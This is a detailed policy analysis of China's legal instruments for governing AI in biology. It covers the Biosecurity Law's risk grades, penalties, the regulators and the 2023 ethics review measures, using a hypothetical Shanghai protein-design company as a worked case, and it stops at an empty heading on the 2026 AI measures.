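# How China governs AI in biology: its policy instruments and how they have changed

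## AI in biology and how China makes rules

China has no single law on artificial intelligence in biology. Its legislature, cabinet and several ministries govern the field with two sets of rules that developed separately. One covers biotechnology (laboratories, human samples, drugs and dangerous organisms), and the other covers AI, mostly online services and the companies that offer them. Both sets use the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security" (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025, *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*). The legal term *shengwu anquan*, usually translated as "biosecurity", therefore covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

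AI in biology means AI systems that analyse, predict or design biological material, or that plan and run biological experiments.

### What the systems do

Much of the work concerns proteins, the molecules that carry out most tasks in a cell. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order is set by a gene. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Finding that shape by experiment can take months. A structure prediction model, trained on structures that laboratories have already solved, predicts the likely shape from the amino acid sequence. Boltz-2 is a widely used open model of this kind, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey of the field for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security non-profit.

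Sequence design works in the opposite direction. The user specifies what a protein should do, such as bind to a certain spot on a tumour cell, and the model proposes a protein that might do it. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released one such model, RFdiffusion3, as open-source software in December 2025. It is a diffusion model, which means it was trained to restore structures that its developers had scrambled with random noise. To design something new, it starts from noise alone and removes it step by step to produce a structure that meets the user's conditions. It runs about ten times faster than its predecessor and does in one program what used to take several. Researchers reported in early 2026 that proteins they had designed with RFdiffusion bound their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do. Models like these, trained on biological data to predict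 or propose proteins, genes or other structures, are called biological design tools.

Teran cites a November 2025 comparison in which general DNA models, trained on whole genomes, did worse than specialised models at predicting how active a gene will be and at identifying mutations that change its activity. Further training on the specific task may close the gap.

General-purpose models, usually language models not built for biology, summarise papers and answer questions. As coding agents, they now also write and run the programs that operate biological design tools, so researchers can give instructions in ordinary language. Some can also direct laboratory equipment. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company that rents out automated laboratories, worked with OpenAI on a project in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments, using each round of results to design the next. The experts Teran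 interviewed were cautious about this, because such laboratories can automate a particular workflow but cannot move between tasks as a human researcher does, and physical work remains the slow part. But CISS's *AI × Bio* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes AI as changing from a collection of separate tools into infrastructure that connects the whole cycle of hypothesis, design and experiment.

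### Two ways of raising risk

All of this is dual use, meaning it can be used for benefit or harm, and the harm could arise in two largely unrelated ways.

Someone without training who wants to grow or alter a dangerous organism has to find the right methods and understand why an attempt failed. A general-purpose model can supply knowledge they lack, which could shorten that process. Researchers call the gain in ability "uplift" and disagree about its size. A model may score well on written biology questions and still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory, so the most important studies compare how non-experts do there with and without AI help. Teran describes the early results of these studies as mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic judged that the models they released in April 2026 give meaningful help to users with some technical background but fall short of expert-level assistance with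 novel catastrophic weapons.

A biological design tool can propose something that does not exist in nature. The people it helps are more likely to be skilled already, since a design is harmless until someone makes it. Existing checks could miss a dangerous design because they look for what is already known. Companies that make DNA to order commonly compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, but a designed protein could keep a harmful function while its sequence resembles nothing on the list. Analysts have raised this objection to a bill now before the United States Senate that would make such checks compulsory, and they propose screening for predicted function instead. The danger may be limited for now, because current biological models predict the effects of viral mutations poorly and do worst on cases far from their training data.

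The distinction matters for regulation because refusals and account bans do little to control design tools. A chat service can refuse a question, but a design tool takes coordinates and sequences as input and often holds no conversation. It may also be an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The two routes could also merge. According to Teran, within two to five years, models that design, test and retrain in a continuous automated loop may remove the need for the bench skill that now limits who can turn a design into a working organism or molecule.

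### The ranks of Chinese instruments

A Chinese document on AI or biology may be a statute backed by prison terms or a set of recommendations, and its title does not always show which. Two National People's Congress statutes largely determine a document's legal force. The *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) sets out who may make which kind of rule, and the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) sets out which punishments each kind of rule may create.

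| Instrument | Who issues it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any duty, with any penalty; only a law can define a crime or take away personal freedom |
| State Council regulation | The State Council (the cabinet), by order of the Premier | Duties backed by fines, confiscation, closure or loss of licence, but no detention |
| Ministry measure | One ministry or several together | Duties that carry out a higher rule, with penalties inside the limits of that rule |
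| Mandatory standard (GB) | The national standards administration | Compliance with a technical specification; the penalty comes from a law or regulation |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The same body | Nothing directly, though regulators use it as a yardstick |
| Technical framework | A technical committee such as TC260 | Nothing |
| Ethics guideline | Ministries or official expert groups | Nothing, unless a binding rule takes it up |
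| Voluntary code | Scientists, universities or companies | Only what its adopters accept |

Ministry rules are the weakest of China's binding instruments. A ministry may not add to anyone's obligations without some basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. If no law or regulation covers a subject yet, the ministry can set a warning, a public criticism or a limited fine. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on how to apply the penalty statute, caps these fines at 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars), or 200,000 yuan if the violation touches life, health or financial safety and has done harm. Higher fines need the State Council's approval. These sums are minor for a company that spends millions on training a model, so the force of a ministry measure depends almost entirely on the statute above it. If one act breaks several provisions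 that each carry a fine, the authorities may impose only the heaviest.

Under Article 16 of the penalty statute, documents ranking below a ministry measure may not create administrative penalties. The State Council's notice declares void any such document that does.

The legal rank of some documents is unclear. Chinese ministries often issue binding measures "for trial implementation", which they are expected to revise. One example is the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the trial measures on ethics review of research. Ten bodies issued them as a numbered notice, whereas the Legislation Law requires a ministry's rule to be issued by an order that the minister signs. Institutions follow the notice's instruction to carry out the measures. But if a document's form determines its legal rank, the measures cannot create their own fines, and any punishment must come from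 the statutes they are based on, such as the law on scientific and technological progress.

Lower-ranking instruments also matter. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide to the rules as of 2026, notes that regulators and industry widely refer to recommended standards when judging whether a company has complied with the law. Qiao-Franco and van Beek see technical standards as a way for Chinese officials to experiment with regulation, and on that reading a framework can be an early version of a later requirement.

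China still has no dedicated AI statute. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, and two proposals by groups of scholars have no legal effect. Under general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, ministries have issued narrow measures one technology at a time, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, the labelling of AI-made content and companion chatbots. The guide calls this a "small-incision" approach. In biotechnology, by contrast, ministries can build on a dedicated statute, the Biosecurity Law.

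### The regulators and the reform of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on AI. It wrote most of the AI measures, keeps the register in which companies must file certain algorithms, and runs security assessments. In April 2026 it opened a national campaign against AI services for faults such as skipping the filing or mislabelling their output, and in June it set up a public complaints platform. Its authority mainly covers services. The 2023 generative AI measures, for instance, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in China, but not to research and development that the public cannot use.

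TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, drafts the standards on AI safety. It also issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that classifies AI risks and suggests responses.

Four ministries and the agency that approves medicines share most of the remaining responsibilities. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research, including research on AI. The National Health Commission covers hospitals and medical research, while the National Medical Products Administration decides on drugs and medical devices. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps to write its standards and ethics rules, and the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs handles genetically modified crops and animals. The Ministry of Commerce has a somewhat separate role, licensing exports of sensitive goods and technology.

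This division dates in part from March 2023, when the National People's Congress passed a reorganisation that split up the science ministry's responsibilities. According to the official text in People's Daily's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023), the ministry handed its planning of rural science to the agriculture ministry and its planning of high-technology industry and science parks to the industry ministry. The health commission received part of the planning of science for social purposes, along with the China National Center for Biotechnology Development. The centre's transfer was important because, as Jiang and Cui (2024) reported in *Caixin Weekly*, the centre had housed the office that manages human genetic resources, meaning human samples and the information that researchers derive from them.

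The science ministry kept basic research, the national laboratories and research integrity. According to CSET's English translation, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), the plan also created a Central Science and Technology Commission within the Communist Party and made the ministry its executive arm. The national committee on research ethics, previously a State Council body, became an expert committee under the new commission. Responsibility for coordinating how data is shared and used went to a new National Data Bureau, which the Macau Daily Times described at the time as answering to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency.

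Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that the science and industry ministries lean towards light rules and the CAC towards strict ones. In April 2025, the two researchers expected the science and industry ministries to gain influence as the government worried about growth. The CAC's campaign a year later fits that forecast poorly, although it targeted online services and had little to do with research.

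When a subject falls to more than one ministry, Article 92 of the Legislation Law allows either the State Council to make a regulation or the ministries to write a joint rule. Rules of different ministries have equal rank, and the State Council resolves conflicts between them. The trial measures on ethics review, for example, were issued jointly by ten bodies, including the ministries for science, health, industry and agriculture, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science commission of the armed forces, but not the CAC.

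### A company in Shanghai

A hypothetical project illustrates the effect of these arrangements. A company wants to find new protein drugs. It is based in Zhangjiang, the Shanghai science district where, as Teran notes, firms combine molecular design, synthesis, and cell and animal studies under one roof.

The company first trains a protein-design model. Some of the training data are protein and gene sequences that scientists around the world have deposited in public databases. The rest are genetic sequences from Chinese patients' samples, linked to medical information. The finished model is a biological design tool that proposes several hundred proteins that might act on the disease.

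So far the designs exist only as computer files. The company then writes the most promising ones as DNA sequences and orders the DNA from a firm that makes it. Its scientists put the DNA into cells, the cells produce the proteins, and the scientists measure which proteins bind to the target and which harm the cells. Most fail, but one does well enough in cells and then in animals for the company to take it into clinical trials as a drug.

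Finally, the company releases the model's weights on the internet, hoping to build its reputation and benefit from improvements others make. Anyone, in China or abroad, can then download the model, train it further on other data and use it to generate proteins the company never considered.

The Tsinghua podcast discusses whether safeguards for such work belong in the model, in the tools built on it, at the point where the DNA is made, or in the laboratory. The Shanghai project involves all four stages. Chinese officials wrote some of the rules covering these stages for laboratories and others for online AI services, which raises the question of how far the two sets connect.

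## The Biosecurity Law and the risk grading of biotechnology research

The Biosecurity Law is the top statute in China's rules on biotechnology. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed it on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. The committee amended it on 26 April 2024, according to NPC Observer's page *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Its 88 articles cover epidemics, biotechnology research, laboratories that handle pathogens, human genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes, bioterrorism and biological weapons.

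The Biosecurity Law mentions neither AI nor software. Whether it applies to a protein that exists only as a computer file depends on its general terms, especially how it defines biotechnology research and ranks that research by risk. The risk ranking is much older than the law.

### From genetic engineering to gene-edited babies

China's science commission, which later became the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued the country's first measures on the safety of genetic engineering in 1993, as the technology was becoming established. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (Zhang, 2026) describes four safety levels based on potential harm and a central system of approval. The measures covered altered organisms from the first experiment through intermediate testing and industrial production to their release, as well as the use of products made from them. They remained in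 force until 2025.

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it far easier to alter DNA at a chosen spot, and in 2015 Chinese scientists became the first to use it on a disease gene in human embryos. According to Zhang, the argument that followed led directly to new rules. One result was the science ministry's 2017 measures on the safety of biotechnology research and development, which cover biotechnology research generally and divide it into three risk categories. Human gene editing and work on highly pathogenic microbes are in the highest.

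A year later a Chinese team edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Zhang reads the case as proof that the existing rules on researchers were too loose. In 2019 the government published several drafts for comment, including a State Council regulation on the safety of biotechnology research and development. Because such a regulation ranks above ministry rules, it would have allowed much heavier penalties than the science ministry could set by itself.

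The draft Biosecurity Law appeared in the same year, but its origins go back to 2014, when the Communist Party leadership adopted a broad concept of national security that includes biological risks. A March 2026 report by the Asia Centre for Health Security (Asia CHS) traces that shift to the SARS epidemic of 2003, the growth of the biotechnology industry and the spread of disease across borders.

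### How the draft became law

Gao Hucheng, who chaired the legislature's environment committee, presented the draft on 21 October 2019. In his speech, published in the gazette of the National People's Congress, he cited epidemics, laboratory leaks, bioterrorism and the misuse of biotechnology, and said that Chinese law had no suitable penalties for recent cases of misuse. He did not mention the gene-edited babies, but he almost certainly had them in mind. Delegates had submitted twelve motions for such a law since 2013.

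The COVID-19 pandemic then sped up the work. By the second reading, on 26 April 2020, legislators had added duties to monitor and report disease and to trace its source. They had also rewritten the provisions on biotechnology research, because members of the Standing Committee, ministries and experts feared that well-meant research could be misused. This revision introduced the three risk grades, researchers' duty to assess the risk of their own work, and the rule on who may do riskier work, as Cong Bin of the legislature's constitution and law committee explained to the session.

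The revision also removed the criminal penalties that Gao's committee had written into the draft, because Cong's committee wanted all crimes kept in the Criminal Law. An amendment to that law in December 2020 created three relevant offences, none of which covers designing a dangerous organism: illegally collecting human genetic resources or smuggling them out of China, implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos, and illegally introducing or releasing invasive species.

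The 2024 amendment was administrative. In March of that year, a State Council decree transferred responsibility for human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health commission. In April, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress made the same change to the Biosecurity Law, in a single decision that also amended the laws on agricultural technology and on the protection of minors.

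### Coordination, lists and security review

Article 10 puts the Party's central national security body in charge of biosecurity strategy. Below it, Article 11 sets up a national coordination mechanism that includes the ministries for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs, along with military bodies. Zhang reports that the health commission leads the mechanism. The translation in China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) gives those members as a complete list, but the Chinese text has *deng* ("and others") after the named ministries. The CAC and the industry ministry, which regulate most AI, could therefore join without any change to the law.

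The mechanism has limited power over its members. Gao described a system in which separate departments manage under a coordinating body that steps in when they disagree or need to act together. Each ministry still makes and enforces the rules in its own field.

The mechanism must run a national system to monitor biosecurity risks and give early warning (Article 14), and regularly assess risks (Article 15). Ministries must send biosecurity data to a shared national platform (Article 16). *China Enacts Biosecurity Law* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Covington, notes that the law does not define biosecurity data. Under a broad interpretation, the platform could collect all the clinical trial data that companies submit before sharing them with foreign partners.

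Officials could most easily bring AI under the law through Article 18. It requires the State Council and its ministries to draw up and update lists of materials, equipment, technologies, activities and important biological data that bear on biosecurity. A ministry could add a class of biological design tools to a list of technologies, or a collection of virus sequences to a list of data, without an amendment to the law, though Article 15 requires a risk assessment first. Article 19 adds a system of technical standards, which the national biosecurity coordination mechanism must keep consistent across fields.

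Article 20 requires departments of the State Council to conduct a biosecurity review of "major matters and activities" in biology that affect or may affect national security. The law sets no threshold for what counts as major, no procedure, no deadline and no separate penalty for avoiding review. The April 2020 draft specifically required a security review before foreign investors could set up a laboratory and before anyone passed on genetic information that might affect national security. The final text dropped both requirements, leaving only the general power. Officials could use it to review a company whose protein model they thought strategically sensitive, but the company could not know this in advance.

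Inspectors have more clearly defined powers. Under Articles 25 and 26, they may enter premises, copy records, question staff, seal sites and seize equipment, and those they inspect must cooperate. The authorities also record violations in the national credit information system, where other agencies can see them.

### The three grades of research

Article 34 prohibits biotechnology research, development and application that endangers public health, damages biological resources or harms ecosystems. Article 35 makes each organisation responsible for the safety of its own work and requires it to train staff, follow up on projects and report regularly.

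Article 36 of the Biosecurity Law divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk, according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. The law leaves it to the ministries for science, health and agriculture to decide which activities belong in each grade. Together with other departments, they must publish the classification standards and a directory of activities.

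Under Article 37, anyone who does biotechnology research must judge which risk grade the work belongs to, watch for changes in the risk and respond to them. A project that begins as low risk may move up a grade if, for example, the scientists replace a harmless test protein with part of a virus.

Article 38 contains the main restrictions on medium- and high-risk work:

- Only a legal person established in China may do it. This rules out individuals and foreign organisations acting directly from abroad. A foreign company's Chinese subsidiary qualifies.
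- The organisation must obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. The article does not say which grade needs approval and which needs only filing.
- It must carry out a risk assessment, and prepare a plan to control the risks and another for emergencies.

Low-risk work needs none of these. It remains subject to the general safety norms and to the duty to keep the grade under review.

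Article 39 covers equipment and biological agents on an official control list. Organizations that buy or import listed items must register them, so that the authorities can trace them, and report the purchase. Individuals may not buy or hold them. The law does not name any equipment, but the list could include machines that make DNA, which would matter as such machines become small enough for a single laboratory to own.

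The system is weak because much of it depends on documents that ministries were supposed to write later. Zhang's review, published in June 2026, lists the laws, regulations and ministry rules on medical biotechnology since the 1980s. It includes no classification standard or directory under Article 36, and the 2017 measures are still the current ministry rule on research safety. The State Council regulation drafted in 2019 is not among those listed as in force, although the State Council has since issued a separate regulation on clinical research with new medical biotechnologies. Nearly six years after the law passed, researchers must still look to the 2017 categories for examples of what belongs in the highest of the law's three grades.

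### At the laboratory bench

The rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes are much more complete, because they began earlier and in response to accidents. During and after the SARS epidemic, researchers became infected in laboratories and the virus escaped. The State Council responded in November 2004 with a regulation on the biosafety of pathogenic microbe laboratories. It divides microbes into four groups by danger and treats the top two as highly pathogenic. Health and agriculture officials publish lists that assign each microbe to a group. The health commission's list, which covers microbes that infect people, was last revised in 2023.

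The State Council revised the regulation in 2016 and 2018. The 2018 revision dropped the special certificate that laboratories had needed to experiment on highly pathogenic microbes, and refers instead to laboratories of levels three and four, the two highest levels of containment. These laboratories still need approval for experiments on a particular microbe. If a laboratory goes ahead without approval, officials must stop the work and have the microbes destroyed or handed over to an official collection. If disease spreads as a result, the institution that set up the laboratory must remove or dismiss the managers responsible. In 2025 the health commission replaced the 2006 measures on these approvals with new ones.

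The Biosecurity Law adopted this system and gave it a higher legal rank. Under Articles 44 to 46, a laboratory must be approved or file with the authorities before it opens, and individuals may not set one up. Experiments must take place at the right containment level, and work on highly pathogenic microbes needs approval from the provincial government or above. Article 48 makes the head of the laboratory and the legal representative of its parent organisation personally responsible for its safety, and Article 49 puts the security of high-level laboratories under police supervision.

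Article 46 bans unapproved experiments on pathogenic microbes that have not yet been found in China. This might help control AI-designed organisms, although the drafters probably had imported and eradicated diseases in mind. On a literal reading, the ban covers a virus that a model has designed from scratch, because that virus has not been found anywhere. It would apply from the first experiment, even if the virus was not on an official list, which would avoid the main weakness of list-based control. However, the ban covers only laboratory work, and it works only if the scientists recognise that they have made a pathogen.

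The laboratory rules barely apply to the Shanghai company as long as it tests its proteins in ordinary cells. Article 85 defines pathogenic microorganisms as those that can infect people or animals, which excludes human cell lines and harmless strains of bacteria. If the company tested a protein against a live dangerous virus, the whole system of rules would apply.

### Weapons, bioterrorism and Article 63

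Article 61 bans the development, manufacture, acquisition, storage, possession and use of biological weapons. It also bans inciting, funding or helping anyone else to develop or acquire them "in any way". The definition in Article 85 covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of any origin or method of production", in types and quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. A toxin designed by an AI model would be a biological weapon on the same terms as one taken from a plant. The design file would not be a weapon, but Article 61 would forbid supplying it to a weapons maker, as a form of help.

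Under Article 62, ministries must publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or biological weapons. Article 63 requires ministries and military bodies to monitor and investigate the import, export, acquisition, production, transfer and release of these items, and to take necessary preventive measures.

Article 63 binds only the state, so it does not require developers to watch for misuse of their models. It requires officials to watch for the transfer of technology that could help make a weapon. If they found that a design tool was such a technology, the article would give them a reason to act. Officials currently control such transfers mostly through the lists used in export control, which has its own regulation.

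### What violations cost

The fines vary widely, and the largest are far above anything a ministry could set by itself.

| Violation | Article | Fine on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology activity that the state prohibits | 74 | 1 million to 10 million yuan; 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million yuan |
| Breach of the national safety norms for biotechnology research | 75 | Optional, 20,000 to 200,000 yuan; 200,000 to 2 million yuan after a refusal to correct the fault or serious consequences |
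| Pathogen experiments at the wrong laboratory level or without approval | 76 | None; a warning, and destruction or surrender of the microbes |
| Buying controlled equipment or agents without registering or reporting them | 78 | Optional, 100,000 to 1 million yuan |

The higher range under Article 75 comes from the Chinese text. The English version in China Daily mistakenly repeats the lower range, which understates the maximum by a factor of ten.

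Under Article 74, the legal representative and others directly responsible can also be fined 100,000 to 200,000 yuan and banned from biotechnology work for ten years to life. For a scientist, the ban is the heavier punishment. Article 76 is more lenient toward unapproved experiments on highly pathogenic microbes. It sets no fine, and managers lose their posts only if the experiment has serious consequences, such as an outbreak. The experiment may also violate the safety norms or the Criminal Law.

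The Biosecurity Law has no specific penalty for skipping the approval or filing that Article 38 requires, or for an organisation that takes no measures to control risk, although the April 2020 revision had proposed the second of these penalties. Officials would have to rely on Article 75, which punishes breaches of "the national safety norms", or on Article 83, which refers to penalties in other laws. If the science ministry's 2017 measures count as those norms, Article 75 gives them the statutory fine they originally lacked. The penalty is then only as clear as the measures, which were written three years before the law.

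### Does design on a computer count?

The Shanghai company trains a model, generates several hundred proteins and puts no DNA in a cell until much later. Whether its work in those first months counts as biotechnology research depends on the definition in Article 85(5). The article defines biotechnology research, development and application as scientific research, technical development, application and similar activities that involve understanding (*renshi*), altering, synthesising or using living things (*shengwu*) through the principles of science and engineering. The Chinese is clearer than the translation in China Daily, which has "recognizing, transforming, synthesizing and using creatures".

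A broad reading starts from the verb *renshi*, which means coming to know or understand something, and a person can do that without touching it. Training a model on millions of gene and protein sequences is an attempt to understand living things by scientific methods, and the company wants that understanding so that it can synthesise something. The law's purpose also supports this reading. Gao told the legislature that the law should draw the boundaries of biotechnology and prevent its misuse, and misuse could begin with a design. Article 37 supports it too, since a company has to follow changes in risk, which is hard to do if it starts only after choosing which proteins to make.

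On a narrow reading, the definition does not cover work on proteins, because all four verbs apply to living things and a protein is not alive. The drafters could have used the wider term "biological factors", which Article 85(1) defines to include toxins and other bioactive substances as well as animals, plants and microbes, but they did not use it in the definition of biotechnology research. Gao also described the laboratory as the platform on which biotechnology research takes place. The grades in Article 36 measure harm to health, farming and the environment, which a file on a hard disk does not cause by itself. If *renshi* were enough, a statistician who compares published genomes would have to give the government a risk judgement, which seems more than the legislature intended.

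The broad reading fits the law's wording better, and the example of the statistician is a weaker objection than it appears. Low-risk research carries only light duties, so covering a great deal of harmless work adds little burden. But the broad reading also achieves little, because even if the law covers computer design, nothing published under Article 36 classifies a design tool as medium or high risk. The company would therefore judge its own work to be low risk and carry on without approval or filing. Someone designing a more dangerous virus on a computer should not judge that work to be low risk, but the law would depend on that person's honesty. Neither Gao's speech nor Cong's report mentions computer design.

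Different parts of the law apply to the company at different stages. Chapter 6, on human genetic resources, applies from the start because the company's training data came from patient samples. When the company orders DNA, no article requires the supplier to check the sequence or the customer. Once its scientists put the DNA into cells, they are altering living things, and Articles 34 to 38 apply on either reading. The company would again judge the risk itself, and a candidate drug in ordinary cells would probably count as low risk. Under Article 40, clinical research on new biomedical technologies needs ethics approval and a qualified medical institution, although a conventional protein drug also has to satisfy drug law.

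Publishing the model's weights is the step the law covers least. Releasing a tool for others to use might count as an application of biotechnology. Article 41 requires ministries to follow up on such applications and control them where they find a risk, but they may be able to do little once the weights are online. The ban on helping to make biological weapons does not mention intent, yet it is hard to apply to a company that publishes a general tool without knowing who will download it. Officials would have a clearer legal basis to act if the technology were listed under Article 18 or Article 62.

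### Whether the law joined the system up

Chinese specialists still find problems in the system that the law was meant to unify. *China's biosafety/biosecurity governance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a perspective article in a medical journal, discusses how that system evolved, the challenges it faces and how it should be designed.

Zhang divides the history into three stages and calls the present one "maturity". In his account, the pandemic turned scattered, reactive rules into a system that covers every stage from research to application and export, with the Biosecurity Law at the top. He adds that China has had no severe biosecurity incident involving medical technology since 2020. The worst reported case, which the courts decided in 2025, concerned the smuggling of pregnant women's blood samples. This record supports his account less strongly than it seems to, because a review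 of published sources would miss unreported incidents, and Zhang himself criticises the system for giving the public little information.

The law can unify principles while leaving the work divided among ministries, so even a mature system can have gaps. Gao presented separate ministries under a coordinating body as the intended solution. Asia CHS, written by a China-based fellow of the centre, credits the law with unifying a fragmented system but places the remaining gaps where one ministry's field meets another's. AI in biology lies on such a boundary. Zhang lists it first among the system's challenges, because developers can train the same kind of model to design a harmless virus for gene therapy or a more dangerous one that escapes vaccines. He asks for a more integrated and adaptable framework but does not propose a specific rule.

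The law may also be out of date. Huo, Wang and Li (2025), Chinese scholars who examined the law as amended in 2024, argue that it lags behind gene editing and synthetic biology, assesses their risks poorly, and needs a mechanism for regular revision. But the lists in Article 18 and the directory in Article 36 were meant to let ministries keep up without new legislation. For research safety at least, the delay comes from the ministries, which have not yet published the directory, and amending the law faster would not fix that.

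## Ethics review, from the gene-edited babies to the 2026 AI measures

Under the Biosecurity Law, researchers mostly grade the risk of their own work. Ethics review adds a committee, which must approve a project before it starts and check on it afterwards. Chinese hospitals already had such committees in 2018, when a scientist in Shenzhen bypassed them, but they dealt mainly with patients in clinical studies, and the penalties for ignoring them were light.

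### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology, announced the birth of gene-edited twins (BioNews, *Ethical guidelines for human genome editing research published in China*, 2024). He had recruited couples in which the man carried HIV and the woman did not. He tried to use CRISPR to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The medical reason was weak because fertility clinics could already keep a father's virus from reaching an embryo by washing his sperm. Another woman in the study later gave birth to a third edited child.

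Several rules already applied when the gene-edited babies were announced. The government's 2024 guideline on genome editing, *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引*, lists four of them: the 1993 measures on genetic engineering, the 2001 measures on assisted reproduction, the 2017 measures on biotechnology research and the 2018 measures on the clinical use of medical technologies. A 2003 health ministry standard also forbade fertility clinics to alter the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. None of these rules made this a crime.

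In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about 430,000 US dollars). Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the group had forged its ethics approval, so a stricter committee would not have stopped him, but a hospital that could check the approval against an official register might have.

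The December 2020 amendment to the Criminal Law closed this gap, and implanting a gene-edited embryo now carries up to seven years in prison in especially serious cases. Article 1009 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires medical and research work on human genes and embryos to follow the law and state rules, and bars it from endangering health, offending ethics or harming the public interest.

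The government also planned a national science and technology ethics committee and began setting it up in 2019. The committee has little formal power. Under Article 40 of the 2023 ethics review measures, the science ministry must hear its advice on important ethics review matters. Most of its visible work comes from its subcommittees on AI, life sciences and medicine, which draft guidelines.

### From principles to procedures

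In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on strengthening the governance of science and technology ethics. Such opinions set policy for officials but carry no penalties. The offices set out five principles: promoting human well-being, respecting the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. They also told institutions doing sensitive work in the life sciences, medicine and AI to set up ethics committees, and called for a list of high-risk research.

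Each part of the state then had to write its own version. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs more than a hundred research institutes, issued its implementing rules in October 2022. In *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun describe the documents of these years as broad guidance that gave institutions little they could put into practice. They also see the focus widening from medicine and the life sciences to research in general.

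Two sets of measures issued in 2023 set out the procedures for ethics review. The health commission and three other bodies issued the first, *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), in February. It covers life science and medical research that uses people's samples or data, including health records, so a team that never meets a patient may still need approval. Some research on public or anonymised data is exempt, but not if it involves sensitive personal information or commercial interests. It applies to hospitals, universities, research institutes "and others", so it is somewhat unclear whether private companies are covered.

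The science ministry and nine other bodies issued the second set, the trial measures on ethics review, in September 2023. The measures have been in force since 1 December 2023. They apply to every field of research and explicitly cover companies.

### The 2023 measures, from application to follow-up

Institutions in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches "ethically sensitive" areas, which the measures do not define. Others may set one up if they need it. *一文透视《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》*, a lawyers' guide from late 2023, concludes that almost any institution required to conduct ethics reviews will in practice need a committee. It adds that officials look for one when an AI company files its algorithms with the CAC.

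An institution without a suitable committee must ask in writing for another institution's committee to do the review. People without an employer must do the same, but CSET's English version, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), mistranslates this clause as applying to institutions without staff.

A committee needs at least seven members. They must include scientists in the field, experts in ethics and law, men and women, and someone from outside the institution.

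Researchers first assess a project's risks using their institution's own method. They must apply for review if the project uses people, human samples, personal data or laboratory animals, or if another law requires a review. They must also apply if the work involves neither people nor animals but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A protein model trained only on public sequences would need review only on this last ground.

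The application must include the research plan, the likely risks and how the team will control them, an emergency plan, the source of funding, conflicts of interest, consent forms and evidence of where samples and data came from. It must also state how the team will publish its results. For projects that use data and algorithms, the committee checks that the data handling is lawful and that the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

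At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for a new review after changes, or refuse. An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee. After approval, the committee checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or stop it. If the plan changes, or something outside the project changes its risks, the project leader must report this, and the project may need a new review.

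Two committee members can approve small changes to an approved plan, or work whose risks are no greater than those of daily life or a routine health check. In a public emergency such as an epidemic, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours, and nobody may use the emergency as a reason to avoid review or lower its standards.

An institution must register a new committee on a national platform within 30 days and report on the committee's work by 31 March each year. According to the lawyers' guide, the platform was still under construction when the measures came out. Institutions register individual projects there only if the projects are on the list of higher-risk research described below. A forged approval for any other project would therefore be as hard to spot as the one in Shenzhen.

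Forging an approval, starting research without one and exceeding its terms are all violations. The law on scientific and technological progress, which supplies the main sanctions, allows officials to stop the work, recover public money, confiscate illegal gains and bar offenders from publicly funded research. Most of these sanctions matter less to a company that funds its own research. The institution investigates a suspected violation first, unless it or its head is the suspect. In that case, the authority above it investigates or, if there is none, the provincial science department does.

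### When outside experts look again

If research is on an official list, the institution's own committee can give only preliminary approval. The institution must then apply to the provincial authority or the ministry for its sector, which appoints at least five experts, none from the original committee. They examine whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and weighed the risks reasonably. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree, normally within 30 days, and the institution's committee makes its final decision based on the panel's opinion. Follow-up checks take place at least every six months.

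The measures let an institution skip the review by outside experts if the state already licenses the activity and makes ethics a condition of the licence.

The 2023 list has seven items, four in biology and medicine and three in AI. The science ministry can change the list at any time without amending the measures.

### The 2026 measures on AI

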